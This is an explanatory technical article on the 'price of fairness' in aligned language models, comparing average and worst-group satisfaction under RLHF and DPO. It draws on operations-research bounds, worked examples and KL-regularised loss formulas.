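# The price of fairness in aligned language models: average satisfaction against worst-group satisfaction

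## What the price of fairness measures

The price of fairness is the share of average satisfaction that a decision-maker gives up to make the worst-off party as satisfied as possible. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the measure in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), a paper in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and allocation. They considered a central authority that divides resources among parties with competing interests.

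Developers of language models face a similar choice. They train an assistant on people's judgements about which of its answers are better, and people disagree, sometimes along group lines. For example, one group of users may want brief answers while another wants thorough ones. If a single model has to serve everybody, its developer can aim for the highest average satisfaction or for the highest satisfaction in the least satisfied group. The two aims may lead to the same model. When they do not, the price of fairness is the average satisfaction lost by choosing the second aim, as a fraction of the highest achievable average.

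### From comparisons to a trained model

Nobody can observe a user's satisfaction directly, so developers infer it from choices. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. From many such pairwise comparisons the developer fits a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, on which an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

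exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

where r is the reward. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of zero means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means that the annotator picks the better response about 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88 percent. Fitting the model means adjusting the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula. The network can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

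Next the developer trains the policy, which is the language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The goal is the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

The reference model is the language model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers want this penalty because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and because an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The best policy under this objective is found by multiplying each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), then rescaling so that the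 probabilities sum to one. If the reference model gives two responses equally often and one has a reward 0.25 higher, the trained policy gives the better response 56 percent of the time when β is 1 and 92 percent of the time when β is 0.1.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Standard, single-reward RLHF trains one reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons.

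Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. If the best policy follows from the rewards, one can also turn the formula round and write the rewards in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, π the policy, π_ref the reference model and Z(x) a rescaling factor that is the same for every response to a given prompt. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, Z(x) cancels, and the probability of each recorded choice depends on the policy alone. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the adjustments are largest for pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. The reward is implicit in how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

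### The two objectives and the price between them

To measure group satisfaction, a developer needs to know or guess each annotator's group. Suppose each group has its own reward, estimated from that group's comparisons. A group's satisfaction with a policy is then the average of this reward over the policy's responses.

The average objective, which economists call utilitarian, is to find the policy with the highest weighted mean of the groups' satisfactions. It is fully specified only once the weights are stated. The maximin objective is to find the policy under which the least satisfied group is as satisfied as possible. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) took this objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory and trained language models on it. Either objective usually comes with a KL penalty.

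Given the two resulting policies, the price of fairness is

(best average − average under the maximin policy) / best average

with the same weights in every term. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, who adapted DPO to minimise the loss of the group with the highest loss, concede that a worst-group objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance. The price puts a number on that worry.

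*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) defines the price of fairness differently, as the largest relative loss over all possible instances of a problem. The price defined above applies to one instance, with particular groups, weights and permitted policies, and may be far below that maximum.

In return, the developer gets the worst-group gain, which is the rise in the lowest group's satisfaction when the maximin objective replaces the average objective. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) reports a similar measure, the "price of efficiency", which is the fraction of the best attainable minimum that one loses by maximizing the total instead. The paper plots it against the price of fairness so that a manager can see both losses at once.

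The price of fairness is more informative alongside the gain to the worst-off group. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work on combining conflicting feedback, imagine one response worth 2 to every annotator and another worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, so a developer who maximises the average might end up with either. Switching from the second response to the first doubles the satisfaction of the worse-off half at a price of zero. The price is also zero when every group likes the same response best, but in that case the maximin objective changes nothing. The price alone doesn't distinguish these two cases, and the gain alone leaves out what the other groups gave up.

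Both definitions also assume that training finds the best policy for its objective, which it may not. *APPA* (2026) presents an adaptive method for combining groups' feedback and compares it with training on the lowest group's score. On questions on which opinions differ between countries, the models trained on the lowest group's score ended with a lower worst-group score than the models trained with the adaptive method. A measured gain in the worst-group score can therefore be smaller than the gain that was possible.

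### Two groups, two responses

Suppose there are two groups of equal size and one prompt with two possible responses. Response A is worth 1 to the first group and 0.5 to the second. Response B is worth 0 to the first group and 1 to the second. There is no KL penalty, so the developer can choose any mixture of the two responses.

If the policy gives A with probability p, the first group's satisfaction is p and the second group's is 1 − p/2. The equal-weight average is 0.5 + p/4, which rises with p, so maximizing the average means always giving A. The average is then 0.75, and the worse-off second group has a satisfaction of 0.5.

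The maximin objective instead gives A two thirds of the time (p = 2/3). As p falls from 1, the second group's satisfaction rises and the first's falls, so the lower of the two rises until they are equal, where p = 1 − p/2. Both groups then have a satisfaction of 0.667. The average has fallen from 0.75 to 0.667, so the price of fairness is 0.083 / 0.75, or 11.1 percent. A theorem from operations research shows that this is the highest price possible for two equally weighted groups with the same maximum satisfaction. The worst-off group's satisfaction has risen from 0.5 to 0.667, a gain of one third. The price of efficiency, on the 2012 definition, divides the same rise of 0.167 by 0.667 instead of 0.5, which gives 25 percent.

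The price of fairness and the gain from it in this example both depend on mixing the two responses. A developer who had to give the same response every time would choose A under both objectives, since the worse-off group gets 0.5 under A and 0 under B, so there would be no price and no gain. The groups' equal satisfaction of 0.667 is also an average over many answers. In any single answer, the first group gets either 1 or 0.

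### Where the zero lies

The 11.1 percent depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which comparisons cannot reveal. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy for that reward. The constant is therefore harmless with one reward model. It is also harmless when maximizing the average across several groups, since it raises every policy's average equally. But the price is a ratio, so the constant changes it. If we add 1 to every value in the example, the same two policies have averages of 1.75 and 1.667, and the price falls to 4.8 percent.

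A constant that differs between groups distorts the price more, because the maximin objective compares the groups' welfare levels with each other. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure each person's welfare relative to a natural baseline, a model that chooses between the two responses at random. Response A is then worth +0.5 to the first group and −0.25 to the second, and B is worth −0.5 and +0.25. Any policy other than a coin flip now leaves one group below zero, so the coin flip becomes the maximin policy. Average welfare under it is zero, which makes the price 100 percent, even though every annotator would make the same choices as before.

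Neither scale is wrong. Half-satisfaction with A counts as a benefit on the first scale and as a loss relative to random choice on the second. The second scale is usually less drastic over many prompts than in this example, because a group that loses on one prompt can win on another. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied it to 2,387 annotators' choices between language-model responses and found that the model with the highest average welfare still left some annotators worse off than random choice would. They then set a minimum welfare level for every annotator. Mean welfare declined as they raised this floor, and a small number of annotators accounted for the decline. Setting the floor as high as possible gives the maximin objective. There is therefore a real trade-off in data of this kind, but its size in percent means little unless the zero point is known. Operations researchers often rescale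 utilities so that every party has the same maximum, as the example does, but this is a convention for comparing people and doesn't show that their maximum satisfaction is actually equal.

### Whose average

So far the two groups have had equal weight. Suppose instead that each person has equal weight and the first group makes up 80 percent of the population. Always giving A then has an average satisfaction of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The maximin policy stays the same because the minimum does not depend on group sizes. It gives both groups 0.667, so its average is 0.667 whatever the weights. The price of fairness therefore rises to 25.9 percent.

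| Weight on the first group | Best policy for the average | Best average | Price of fairness | Lowest satisfaction, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | always A | 0.900 | 25.9% | 0.5 → 0.667 |
| 50% | always A | 0.750 | 11.1% | 0.5 → 0.667 |
| 33.3% | any mixture | 0.667 | 0% | depends on the mixture |
| 20% | always B | 0.800 | 16.7% | 0 → 0.667 |

If the second group has the 80 percent, the average objective leads to always giving B, and the first group gets nothing. The price is then 16.7 percent, lower than in the first row, even though the worst-off group gains four times as much. The prices alone don't show the size of that gain.

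The price is zero in the row where the second group counts for exactly twice as much as the first, because every mixture then has the same average, including the maximin one. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, protecting people with a welfare floor is equivalent to maximising an average that gives extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. In that sense, a maximin policy is the best policy for some weighted average, though nobody chose the weights in advance.

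Developers who pool all their preference comparisons also weight the groups, even if they don't intend to. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a single reward model learns a weighted sum of the groups' preferences, where each group's weight is its share of the feedback. Annotators may not resemble users, so these weights may match neither the groups' shares of the user population nor equal weighting.

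Pooling also discards information about how strongly people feel. If the first group supplies 40 percent of the annotators, and every annotator marks the response they like more, 60 percent of the labels favour B. Halpern and colleagues' analysis implies that, with only two responses, the reward model will score the majority's choice higher, so training moves the policy towards B. Yet A has the higher average under these weights, 0.7 against 0.6, because the first group cares twice as much about the difference. Halpern and colleagues prove more generally that, except under a special, linear relation between rewards and choices, two populations can produce identical comparison data and still differ in which response has the higher average. An experiment that compares a maximin policy with single-reward RLHF therefore does not measure the price of fairness in the strict sense, since its baseline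 may be well short of the best average.

The right weights depend on what one wants to know. A population-weighted average gives the expected satisfaction of a person drawn at random, and the price based on it is that person's expected loss. It suits a developer asking about total benefit to users. An equal-weight average gives the expected satisfaction of a group drawn at random, so a small group counts as much as a large one. This may be the better measure if the groups have a claim to equal standing, as countries or religions might. Chakraborty and colleagues report their results this way, weighting both test groups equally even for a model trained on ten times as many users from one group as from the other.

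The equal-weight average, however, depends awkwardly on how the groups are drawn. If the second of the two equal groups is split into halves with identical preferences, the first group's weight falls to one third and the price drops from 11.1 percent to zero, even though nobody's preferences have changed and the maximin policy is the same. The population-weighted price stays at 11.1 percent because each person's weight is unchanged. Bertsimas and colleagues faced a similar choice in air traffic, where they measured an airline's delay both by its flights and by the passengers on them. Similar-sized airlines could gain about equally from a better schedule when delay was measured by flights, but not when it was measured by passengers. Equal-weight and population-weighted prices measure different things, so a low figure for one is no evidence of a low figure for the other.

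## The largest possible price: results from operations research

The 11.1 percent in the two-response example is the highest possible price for two equally weighted parties under the conditions of a 2011 theorem by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis. With more parties, the maximum is higher. The theorem is about dividing resources, and a language model doesn't meet all of its conditions, so this section starts with a resource-division problem.

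### Dividing up flight delays

When bad weather reduces airspace capacity, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to decide which flights to delay. According to a 2012 paper by Bertsimas and colleagues, the FAA rationed landing and take-off slots by following the original schedule, a rule widely seen as fair. Researchers had proposed optimization models that would cut total delay by close to 10 percent, but the FAA had adopted none of them. One of the main reasons was that the models left open whether the airlines would share the gains equitably.

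The 2012 paper defines an airline's utility as the minutes of delay it avoids compared with the existing rule. Each possible schedule gives every airline a utility, and the achievable set contains every combination of utilities that some schedule can produce. The FAA can choose the combination with the highest total, or the one that makes the lowest airline utility as high as possible. A language model developer has the same kind of choice, with groups in place of airlines and policies in place of schedules.

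The FAA could estimate the price of fairness from past days of bad weather, but the estimate would depend on which days it picked, and the airlines would have reason to dispute the choice. This is partly why Bertsimas and colleagues favour a worst-case bound, which depends on the number of parties and a few general features of the problem. Such a bound should also be useful to a developer who has not yet collected preference data.

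### The bounds

Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, restate the 2011 theorem and sharpen parts of it. The theorem covers n parties and has four conditions:

- No party's utility is ever negative.
- The achievable set is compact. Utilities have upper limits, and the set includes its own boundary, so a best choice exists.
- The achievable set is convex. If two combinations are achievable, so is every combination on the straight line between them.
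- Every party has the same maximum utility, meaning the most it could get if the authority cared about nobody else.

Under these conditions, the price of max-min fairness (the operations researchers' name for the maximin objective) is at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

The 2011 paper also has a bound for proportional fairness, which selects the combination with the largest product of utilities. Moving away from that combination never produces percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. The price of proportional fairness is at most

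1 − (2√n − 1)/n

Proportional fairness is less demanding than max-min fairness. In the two-response example, it always selects response A, as the average objective does, so it does not reduce average satisfaction.

| Number of parties | Max-min fairness | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, 2023 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
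| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% | 46.7% |

The bounds in the max-min column cannot be lowered, because for every n some problem has a price equal to the bound. The 2011 bound for proportional fairness is reached only when n is a square number, such as 4 or 9. Cao and colleagues found that it is too high for other n because of how the 2011 derivation treats one party, the one that the average objective would satisfy only in part. The derivation effectively treats this party as easy to satisfy in one place and hard to satisfy in another. When they required the same difficulty in both places, they got the lower figures in the last column.

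Both bounds approach 100 percent as the number of parties grows. With 100 parties, the max-min bound is 96.1 percent and the proportional bound is 81 percent. If its conditions hold, the theorem is reassuring for a developer with two groups. But for a developer who sorts annotators into ten groups, it guarantees only that maximin training will preserve at least 33 percent of the best average.

### Why the price cannot be higher

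The proof takes every party's maximum utility to be 1. Let m be the highest utility level that all n parties can reach at once, and let T be the highest total the authority could get by ignoring fairness. The max-min choice gives each party at least m, so its total is at least nm, and the price is at most 1 − nm/T. The rest of the proof shows that T can't be too large when m is small.

This is where convexity comes in. We can let the authority waste utility if it likes, since that never helps with either objective. The point at which everybody has exactly m then lies on the edge of the achievable set, because otherwise all the parties could move up together. At any edge point of a convex set, one can place a flat surface that touches the set there and leaves all of it on one side. With two parties the surface is a straight line, and in general it is a supporting hyperplane. In symbols, there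 are numbers c₁, …, cₙ such that every achievable combination of utilities u₁, …, uₙ satisfies

c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ ≤ 1

with equality at the point where everyone has m. One can think of cᵢ as the cost of a unit of utility for party i, out of a budget of 1.

The costs add up to C = 1/m, because equality holds at the point where everyone has m. No single cost can be greater than 1, because each party can reach a utility of 1 when the others have nothing.

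Cao and colleagues go on to treat the best total as a knapsack problem, in which the authority spends its budget on the cheapest parties first. With equal maxima there is a shorter route. Neither uᵢ nor cᵢ is ever above 1, so the product (1 − uᵢ)(1 − cᵢ) is never negative. Take the combination with the best total, multiply out these products and add them up over all parties. The result is

n − T − C + (c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ) ≥ 0

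The bracket is at most 1, so T + C is at most n + 1. Two positive numbers whose sum is at most n + 1 have a product of at most (n + 1)²/4. Since m = 1/C, the share of the best total that remains under max-min fairness is at least n/(CT), which is at least 4n/(n + 1)².

In the two-response example, A gives the groups 1 and 0.5, while B gives them 0 and 1. The line through these two points is u₁/2 + u₂ = 1, so the costs are 0.5 and 1, and C is 1.5. Always giving A achieves the best total, T, which is also 1.5. Since T and C are equal and sum to n + 1 = 3, both steps of the argument hold with equality. The price is 1 − 2/(1.5 × 1.5), or one ninth.

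### What the worst case looks like

Cao and colleagues show by construction that the bound is exact. When the number of parties is odd, their construction amounts to a bare majority sharing a favourite while each of the others wants something that nobody else values.

Suppose five groups use a model. Response A is worth 1 to three of them, response B is worth 1 only to the fourth, and response C is worth 1 only to the fifth. Under the average objective, the model always gives A, for a total satisfaction of 3. Under the maximin objective, it gives each response a third of the time, so each group's satisfaction is one third and the total is 5/3. The loss is 44.4 percent, as in the table. It is this large because no response satisfies both the fourth and fifth groups, so each needs its own share of the answers. If B satisfied both, the model could split its answers evenly between A and B, each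 group's satisfaction would be 0.5, and the loss would be 16.7 percent.

Bertsimas and colleagues use a communications network to argue that such cases are not far-fetched. Several data flows share a line of links with equal capacity. Each short flow uses one link, while a long flow uses all of them and so takes capacity from every short flow. With two links, one short flow on each and one long flow across both, total throughput is highest when the long flow gets nothing. Max-min fairness gives each flow half a link's capacity, which lowers the total from 2 to 1.5, the 25 percent loss shown in the table for three parties.

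### Unequal maxima and unequal weights

The 2011 paper also covers parties with different maximum utilities. Max-min fairness then compares the share of its own maximum that each party receives. If the maxima are L₁, …, Lₙ and L₁ is the largest, the price is at most

1 − 4(L₁ + … + Lₙ) / [(n + 1)² L₁]

This bound is usually too pessimistic. Cao and colleagues replace it with a tight bound, meaning that for every list of maxima, some achievable set attains it. For two parties with maxima L₁ ≥ L₂, their bound is 1 − (L₁ + L₂)/(2L₁) if L₁ > 2L₂, and 1 − 4L₂(L₁ + L₂)/(L₁ + 2L₂)² otherwise.

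These formulas also cover unequal weights, so they are useful even to a developer whose groups all have the same maximum. A population-weighted average equals the plain total of the groups' satisfactions after each is multiplied by its group's weight. The multiplication changes each group's maximum but not the share of that maximum the group receives, so the max-min choice stays the same. Two groups with 80 and 20 percent of the users therefore behave like two parties whose maxima are in the ratio 4 to 1.

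| Larger group's weight | Ratio of maxima | 2011 bound | 2023 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 66.7% | 2 : 1 | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 80% | 4 : 1 | 44.4% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 9 : 1 | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| close to 100% | very large | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The 11.1 percent bound holds only when the groups have equal weights. When the first group made up 80 percent of the population in the two-response example, the bound was 37.5 percent, so the price could rise to 25.9 percent.

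With n parties, Cao and colleagues show that the price can get arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/n but never reach it. It approaches this limit when one party's maximum utility is far larger than all the others'. The total then consists almost entirely of that party's utility, while max-min fairness may leave it with only 1/n of its maximum. When groups are weighted by size, maximin training can halve the population's average satisfaction if a very small group wants something that is worthless to everyone else. This happens because the minority's satisfaction gets full weight in the maximin objective and almost none in the average, so I would not call it a defect of the theorem.

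### How large the price usually is

In the applications that operations researchers have studied, the price of fairness is often small, even though the worst-case bound can be large. With four airlines the max-min bound is 36 percent, yet the 2012 paper found relatively small losses when it applied fairness criteria to two real days of severe weather. The World Economic Forum's *How to make flight delays fairer* (2015) describes later work by Bertsimas and Shubham Gupta, in which airlines swap slots, and quotes Bertsimas as saying that "the price of fairness is small". Cao and colleagues cite a similar finding by Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014) for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors.

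These are individual applications, and it is hard to know how far they generalize. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (Glazner and Leshem, 2026) studies more systematically how the price of max-min fairness changes as the problem grows. In its model, K indivisible goods are allocated among N agents, with each good going to one agent. Each agent's utility for each good is drawn independently from the same distribution.

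The easier case has a fixed number of agents, N, and a growing number of goods. Giving each good to whoever values it most produces the highest total utility. Since the agents' utilities all come from one distribution, each agent gets about 1/N of the goods, and with enough goods their individual totals are nearly equal. The allocation with the highest total utility is therefore close to max-min fair, and the price of fairness tends to zero. For the proof, the distribution needs only a finite mean and variance.

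If the number of agents grows along with the number of goods, each agent receives only a few goods, and some might get none they value highly. Glazner and Leshem link an agent to a good whenever the agent's utility for it is above a threshold. A theorem of Erdős and Rényi on random graphs shows that every agent can almost certainly be paired with a linked good once the probability of a link is slightly above ln N/N. Even the worst-off agent can then have a good from roughly the top ln N/N of the distribution. Maximizing only total utility can do little better than the top 1/N. For bounded distributions, and for those whose extreme values thin out quickly enough, the ratio between these two levels tends to 1, so the price of fairness again tends to zero. The result does not extend to heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto, where a few utilities are enormous.

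The convergence can be very slow. For N agents with exponentially distributed utilities, the two levels are ln N − ln ln N and ln N. The first is only 72 percent of the second with 1,000 agents, and 81 percent with a million.

The pairing argument for many agents has no counterpart for a language model that gives all groups the same distribution of responses. An allocator can give a good to the agent who values it most, but such a model cannot reserve a response for the group that values it most.

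The argument for a few agents does carry over, with prompts in place of goods. Suppose a model serves a few equally weighted groups on many prompts, and the groups' rewards are independent draws from one distribution. A policy that maximizes the average will favor each group about equally often, so over many prompts the groups end up about equally satisfied and maximin training has almost nothing left to correct. But independence is a strong assumption. A group that loses out on one political question will probably lose out on the next for the same reason. The random model therefore gives some reason to expect a low price of fairness where disagreements are scattered, but very little where the same group keeps losing.

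### Sampling and convexity

Language models meet the theorem's convexity condition more easily than its other conditions, because they sample their responses and a group's satisfaction is an average over those responses. If a developer uses one policy for 30 percent of conversations and another for the remaining 70 percent, each group's satisfaction is the 30/70 weighted average of its satisfaction under the two policies. Bertsimas and colleagues make the same point about allocation problems in general, where randomizing over outcomes turns a nonconvex achievable set into a convex set of expected utilities.

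Without sampling, the bound can fail badly. Suppose two equally weighted groups face a prompt with three possible responses. The first gives them utilities of (1, 0), the second (0, 1), and the third (e, e), where e is a small number. The third might be an evasive answer that neither group finds very useful. If the model must always give the same response, the maximin choice is the evasive one, with a total utility of 2e. The best total is 1, so the price is 1 − 2e, or 98 percent when e is 0.01. A model that can sample could instead give each of the first two responses half the time. Both groups then have an expected utility of 0.5, the total is 1, and the price is zero.

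This still holds when the KL divergence from the reference model is limited. The divergence of a mixture of two policies is never more than the same mixture of their divergences, so if both policies are within the limit, the mixture is too. A single neural network may be unable to reproduce the mixture exactly, but the developer can instead keep both models and pick one at random for each conversation.

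Some applications switch sampling off, so the model always gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. The bound then fails for a single prompt, as in the example, but by less over many prompts, because a deterministic model can favour one group on some prompts and the other group on others. This achieves nearly the same averages as sampling.

All this assumes that expected satisfaction is what matters. With e = 0.4, the coin flip still gives each group 0.5 on average, but any particular answer gives one group nothing. The compromise gives both groups 0.4 every time. Someone who thinks that each answer should be acceptable to everyone might well prefer the compromise, and on that view sampling does not remove the 20 percent price of fairness.

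### Raw rewards and rescaled ones

The condition of equal maxima is harder to meet. When the maxima differ, the theorem applies to the share of its own maximum that each party receives. Maximin training usually compares raw rewards instead, and the bounds above do not hold for raw rewards.

For example, suppose response A is worth 10 to the first group and nothing to the second, while response B is worth nothing to the first and 1 to the second. Always giving A produces the highest total, 10. If the developer equalizes the groups' shares of their maxima, the model gives each response half the time. The total is then 5.5 and the price is 45 percent, which is exactly the 2023 bound for this ratio. If the developer equalizes raw rewards instead, the model gives A one time in eleven. Each group then gets 0.909, the total is 1.818 and the price is 81.8 percent. As the first group's maximum grows,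 the price of raw maximin approaches 100 percent, even with only two groups.

A third option is to divide each group's reward by its maximum before computing anything, including the average. A is then worth (1, 0) and B is worth (0, 1). Every mixture has the same average, so the price is zero. The same two responses therefore have a price of 0, 45 or 81.8 percent, depending on where the developer rescales.

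Cao and colleagues explain that utilities can be rescaled freely, and equal maxima assumed, if they only represent each party's preferences among the options. If the utilities have a meaning of their own, as life-years, minutes of delay and sums of money do, rescaling discards information about who has more at stake.

Rewards from a Bradley–Terry model fit neither description well. They have a unit, because the gap between two rewards determines how often annotators choose the higher-reward response, but this unit reflects how consistently people choose. If one group's annotators are careful and another's are hasty, the first group's reward model will show wider gaps, even if both groups care equally about the answers. The tenfold difference in the example might therefore reflect a real difference in benefit, or mostly a difference in labelling noise. Rescaling would remove the difference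 in either case, and the developer can't tell from the comparisons alone whether this corrects for noise or erases a real difference in benefit.

### The missing zero

Calculating a share of a maximum or a percentage loss also requires a meaningful zero. For airlines, a delay reduction of zero means that the airline is as late as it would have been under the existing rule, but a Bradley–Terry reward has no comparable zero.

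Adding a constant a to every utility multiplies the price by U/(U + a), where U is the best average. In the two-response example U is 0.75, so adding 1 cut the price from 11.1 to 4.8 percent. Adding 10 would cut it to 0.8 percent. Subtracting 0.5 would raise it to 33.3 percent, three times the theorem's maximum for two parties. The theorem does not apply in that case, because it requires non-negative utilities and response B now has utility −0.5 for the first group. For the same reason, it does not apply to the price of 100 percent that came from measuring welfare relative to a coin flip.

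One way to satisfy the theorem's conditions is to give each group a scale from 0 for its worst achievable outcome to 1 for its best. No utility is then negative and all the maxima are equal, so with two equally weighted groups the price cannot exceed 11.1 percent. In the two-response example, this rescaling gives A utilities of (1, 0) and B utilities of (0, 1), and the price is zero. The second group's half-satisfaction with A is now recorded as 0, because A is that group's worst achievable outcome.

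Another natural choice is to measure each group's gain over the reference model, so that zero means no improvement from training. Many policies would then give some group a negative gain. The theorem applies only if the developer excludes these policies, and excluding them may lower the best average used to calculate the price.

Win rates are easier to interpret in this respect, since a win rate of zero means losing every comparison with the baseline model. They still depend on which baseline the developer picks, and different groups may not be able to reach the same maximum.

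For raw rewards, it is safer to report the loss in reward units next to the percentage. In the two-response example, the average falls by 0.083 and the worst-off group gains 0.167. Adding the same constant to all the utilities does not change either figure.

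## How disagreement between groups sets the price

Two developers with the same worst-case bound can have very different prices of fairness, because their groups disagree about different things. The distance between the maximin policy and the average policy determines the price in each case. Each policy is optimal for some weighted average of the group rewards, and only the weights differ.

### Weights chosen against the policy

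Write R_g(π) for the average reward that policy π gives group g. With a KL penalty, the maximin objective is to find the policy with the highest value of

(lowest R_g(π) over all groups g) − β KL(π, π_ref)

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, treat this problem as a game. The lowest of several numbers is also the lowest weighted average that one can form from them, since all the weight can go on the lowest. So we can imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks weights w₁, …, wₙ, none negative and adding up to one, to make the developer's score

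w₁R₁(π) + … + wₙRₙ(π) − β KL(π, π_ref)

as low as possible.

The final score is the same whichever player moves first, although in most games it helps to move second. This follows from the minimax theorem of von Neumann and Sion, which applies because the score is linear in the weights for a fixed policy and concave in the policy for fixed weights. Concavity means that a mixture of two policies scores at least as well as the average of their scores, weighted in the same proportions.

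Suppose, then, that the opponent moves first. The developer now has an ordinary RLHF problem with a single reward, r_w = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, and the best policy has the usual form:

π_w(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r_w(y)/β) / Z_w

The best policy for the weighted average reward r_w scores β log Z_w, where Z_w is the average of exp(r_w/β) over the reference model's responses. With many prompts, the score is the average of β log Z_w over them. The opponent looks for the adverse weights, which are the ones that minimize this score. This search is easy because the score is convex in the weights and there is only one weight per group. The maximin policy is then the best policy for the average reward with the adverse weights.

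Son and colleagues also show that all groups with a positive weight end up equally satisfied, because otherwise the opponent would move weight to the less satisfied ones. Groups with zero weight are at least as satisfied as those with positive weight. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) instead proposes finding one group to carry all the weight, then training on its reward alone. A single group is always enough when the opponent replies to a fixed policy, but generally not when the opponent moves first. The example below includes a case where this shortcut fails.

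Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, describe π_w in another way, which they credit to Shi and colleagues. Suppose the developer trained a separate policy for each group, with the same β. Then π_w is proportional to the product of these policies' probabilities, each raised to the power of its group's weight. The average policy and the maximin policy both combine the groups' policies in this way. If the groups' policies are identical, every choice of weights gives the same policy.

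The adverse weights are hard to guess before training. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained models on randomly drawn weightings of two objectives and stated the weights in the prompt. Draws close to equal weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness they gave a much poorer range of trade-offs, and draws close to the extremes worked better. Lee and colleagues therefore propose shifting the draws during training towards the weightings on which the model does worst.

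### The loss formula

Let v be the weights in the developer's own average, such as population shares, and π_v the average policy. As in the derivation of DPO, we can write r_v in terms of π_v. If we put that expression into the average objective for any policy π, the reference model cancels and leaves

average reward of π − β KL(π, π_ref) = β log Z_v − β KL(π, π_v)

The first term on the right is the best possible score. Every policy therefore falls short of the best score by exactly β times its KL divergence from the average policy. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states the same identity for decisions that take many steps. For the maximin policy it gives

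loss = β KL(maximin policy, average policy)

A simpler expression holds when the two policies are close. Let d(y) be the difference between the two weighted rewards, the one with adverse weights minus the one with the developer's weights. The maximin policy is the average policy with each probability multiplied by exp(d/β) and then rescaled. If d varies little compared with β, then

loss ≈ Var(d) / (2β)

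where the variance is over the policy's responses to a given prompt, averaged over prompts. Liu also proves an upper bound of this form. If the largest and smallest values of d are no more than β apart, the loss is at most 0.72 Var(d)/β, and the 0.72 falls towards one half as the gap shrinks.

With two groups, d is the shift in the first group's weight times the difference between the groups' rewards, so

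loss ≈ (w₁ − v₁)² × Var(r₁ − r₂) / (2β)

where w₁ is the first group's adverse weight. The variance measures how much the groups disagree about the responses that the model actually gives. The squared term measures how far the developer's weights are from those that would protect the worst-off group. If either is zero, so is the loss.

### A worked case

In the two-response example, the first group values response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the second group values A at 0.5 and B at 1. Suppose the groups have equal weight and the reference model produces A and B equally often.

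A's equal-weight average is 0.25 higher than B's, so with β = 0.25 the average policy gives A 73.1 percent of the time. The maximin policy gives A two thirds of the time, as it did without a penalty. The adverse weight on the first group is 0.449. The KL divergence between the two policies is 0.0101, so the exact loss is 0.25 × 0.0101, or 0.0025.

For the approximation, r₁ − r₂ is 0.5 for A and −1 for B, so its variance under the maximin policy is (2/3) × (1/3) × 1.5², or 0.5. With a weight shift of −0.051, the formula gives 0.051² × 0.5 / 0.5, or about 0.0026.

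| β | Adverse weight on the first group | Share of A, average → maximin | Lowest satisfaction, average → maximin | Price in raw reward | Loss with the penalty counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 100% → 66.7% | 0.500 → 0.667 | 11.1% | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 38% | 92.4% → 66.7% | 0.538 → 0.667 | 8.8% | 0.028 |
| 0.25 | 45% | 73.1% → 66.7% | 0.634 → 0.667 | 2.4% | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 80% | 56.2% → 66.7% | 0.562 → 0.667 | −4.1% | 0.023 |
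| 10 | 100% | 50.6% → 52.5% | 0.506 → 0.525 | −0.7% | 0.007 |

The row for β = 0.1 shows why the single-group shortcut fails. The shortcut selects the first group, and a model trained only on that group's reward gives A almost every time. The second group's satisfaction is then 0.5, well below the 0.667 that the maximin policy achieves.

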